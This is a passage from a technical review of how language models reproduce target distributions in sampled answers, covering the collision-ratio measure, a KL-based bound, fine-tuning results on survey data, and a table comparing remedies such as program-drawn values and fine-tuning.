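where C is the collision probability, q is the model's distribution and p is the target. A ratio of 1 is correct, a higher one means the answers are too repetitive, and a lower one means they are too varied. For seven equally likely coat colours, C(p) is 1/7. In the single-attribute coat test, Llama-3.3's colours give a ratio of 6.8 and DeepSeek's give 1.4.

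The paper proves that a model close enough to the target must also have about the right variety. The chance of any event, such as a match between two draws, can differ between two distributions by no more than their TV, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits TV to √(KL/2). A pair of independent draws has twice the KL divergence of a single draw, so

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Supervised fine-tuning is meant to reduce this KL divergence, so with enough data it should restore the variety. The guarantee is loose, however, because a KL divergence of 0.01 for the seven colours still allows a collision ratio of up to 1.7.

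The survey experiment tested four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on two US surveys and the World Values Survey. Each training example paired a question and a demographic group with one real person's answer. Before this training, three of the models were too repetitive. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

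Smaller training sets could make the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B started with a ratio of 0.99 on one US survey, but an early stage of training raised it to 2.22 before it recovered.

Models can also vary too much, as the two Qwen models did on the programming problems in the same study. Fine-tuning on human programs brought them closer to the human level of variation, whereas a method that only adds variation would have moved them further from it.

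A model's answers can therefore vary more and still be wrong, even with a collision ratio of 1. For example, if a question has two possible answers and a model picks A 30% of the time when the target is 70%, the ratio is 1 but the TV is 0.40. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10 on the three surveys, but its median TV from the human answers was at least 0.32 on each. Training on the full data reduced the median TV to between 0.06 and 0.11 across all models and surveys.

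Skobelev and colleagues did not test numerical attributes. For heights, the collision ratio would need a measure of similarity that counts 170 and 171 cm as nearly the same, which their proof allows. A developer with 3,000 real heights could draw from them at random, so fine-tuning makes more sense for things that a program cannot easily draw and insert, such as free-text opinions or writing styles. The fine-tuning examples should come from the target population, since preference ratings can bring back typicality bias.

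Fixing the problem in general-purpose models would require changing instruction tuning. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers for matching a stated distribution, rather than rewarding each answer separately, but they did not test this. Gu and colleagues caution that training for diversity might weaken a model's other abilities.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Target information needed | Independent draws? | Evidence on numbers |
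|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program draws the value | Almost none | Stated distribution or real records | Yes | Correct by construction; surrounding text not tested |
| Model converts a supplied random number | Long reasoning for each draw | Stated distribution | Yes, if the supplied numbers are | Qwen3 models from 8B upwards passed on a normal distribution |
| Model works through a generator by hand | Long reasoning for each draw | Stated distribution | Not with consecutive seeds | Good for uniform targets; failed for a normal distribution |
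| Model states probabilities, program draws | One call per distribution | None, but real data are needed to check it | Yes | None; tested on categories |
| Varied prompts | No extra calls | None | Yes, if each call picks its prompt at random | None; tested on survey answers |
| Dual-seed method | Much longer replies | Stated distribution | Mostly, though strings can repeat | Height SD rose from 6.2 to 11.9 cm (target 10 cm) |
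| Fine-tuning | A training run | Thousands of real examples | Yes, with separate calls | None; tested on survey answers and programs |
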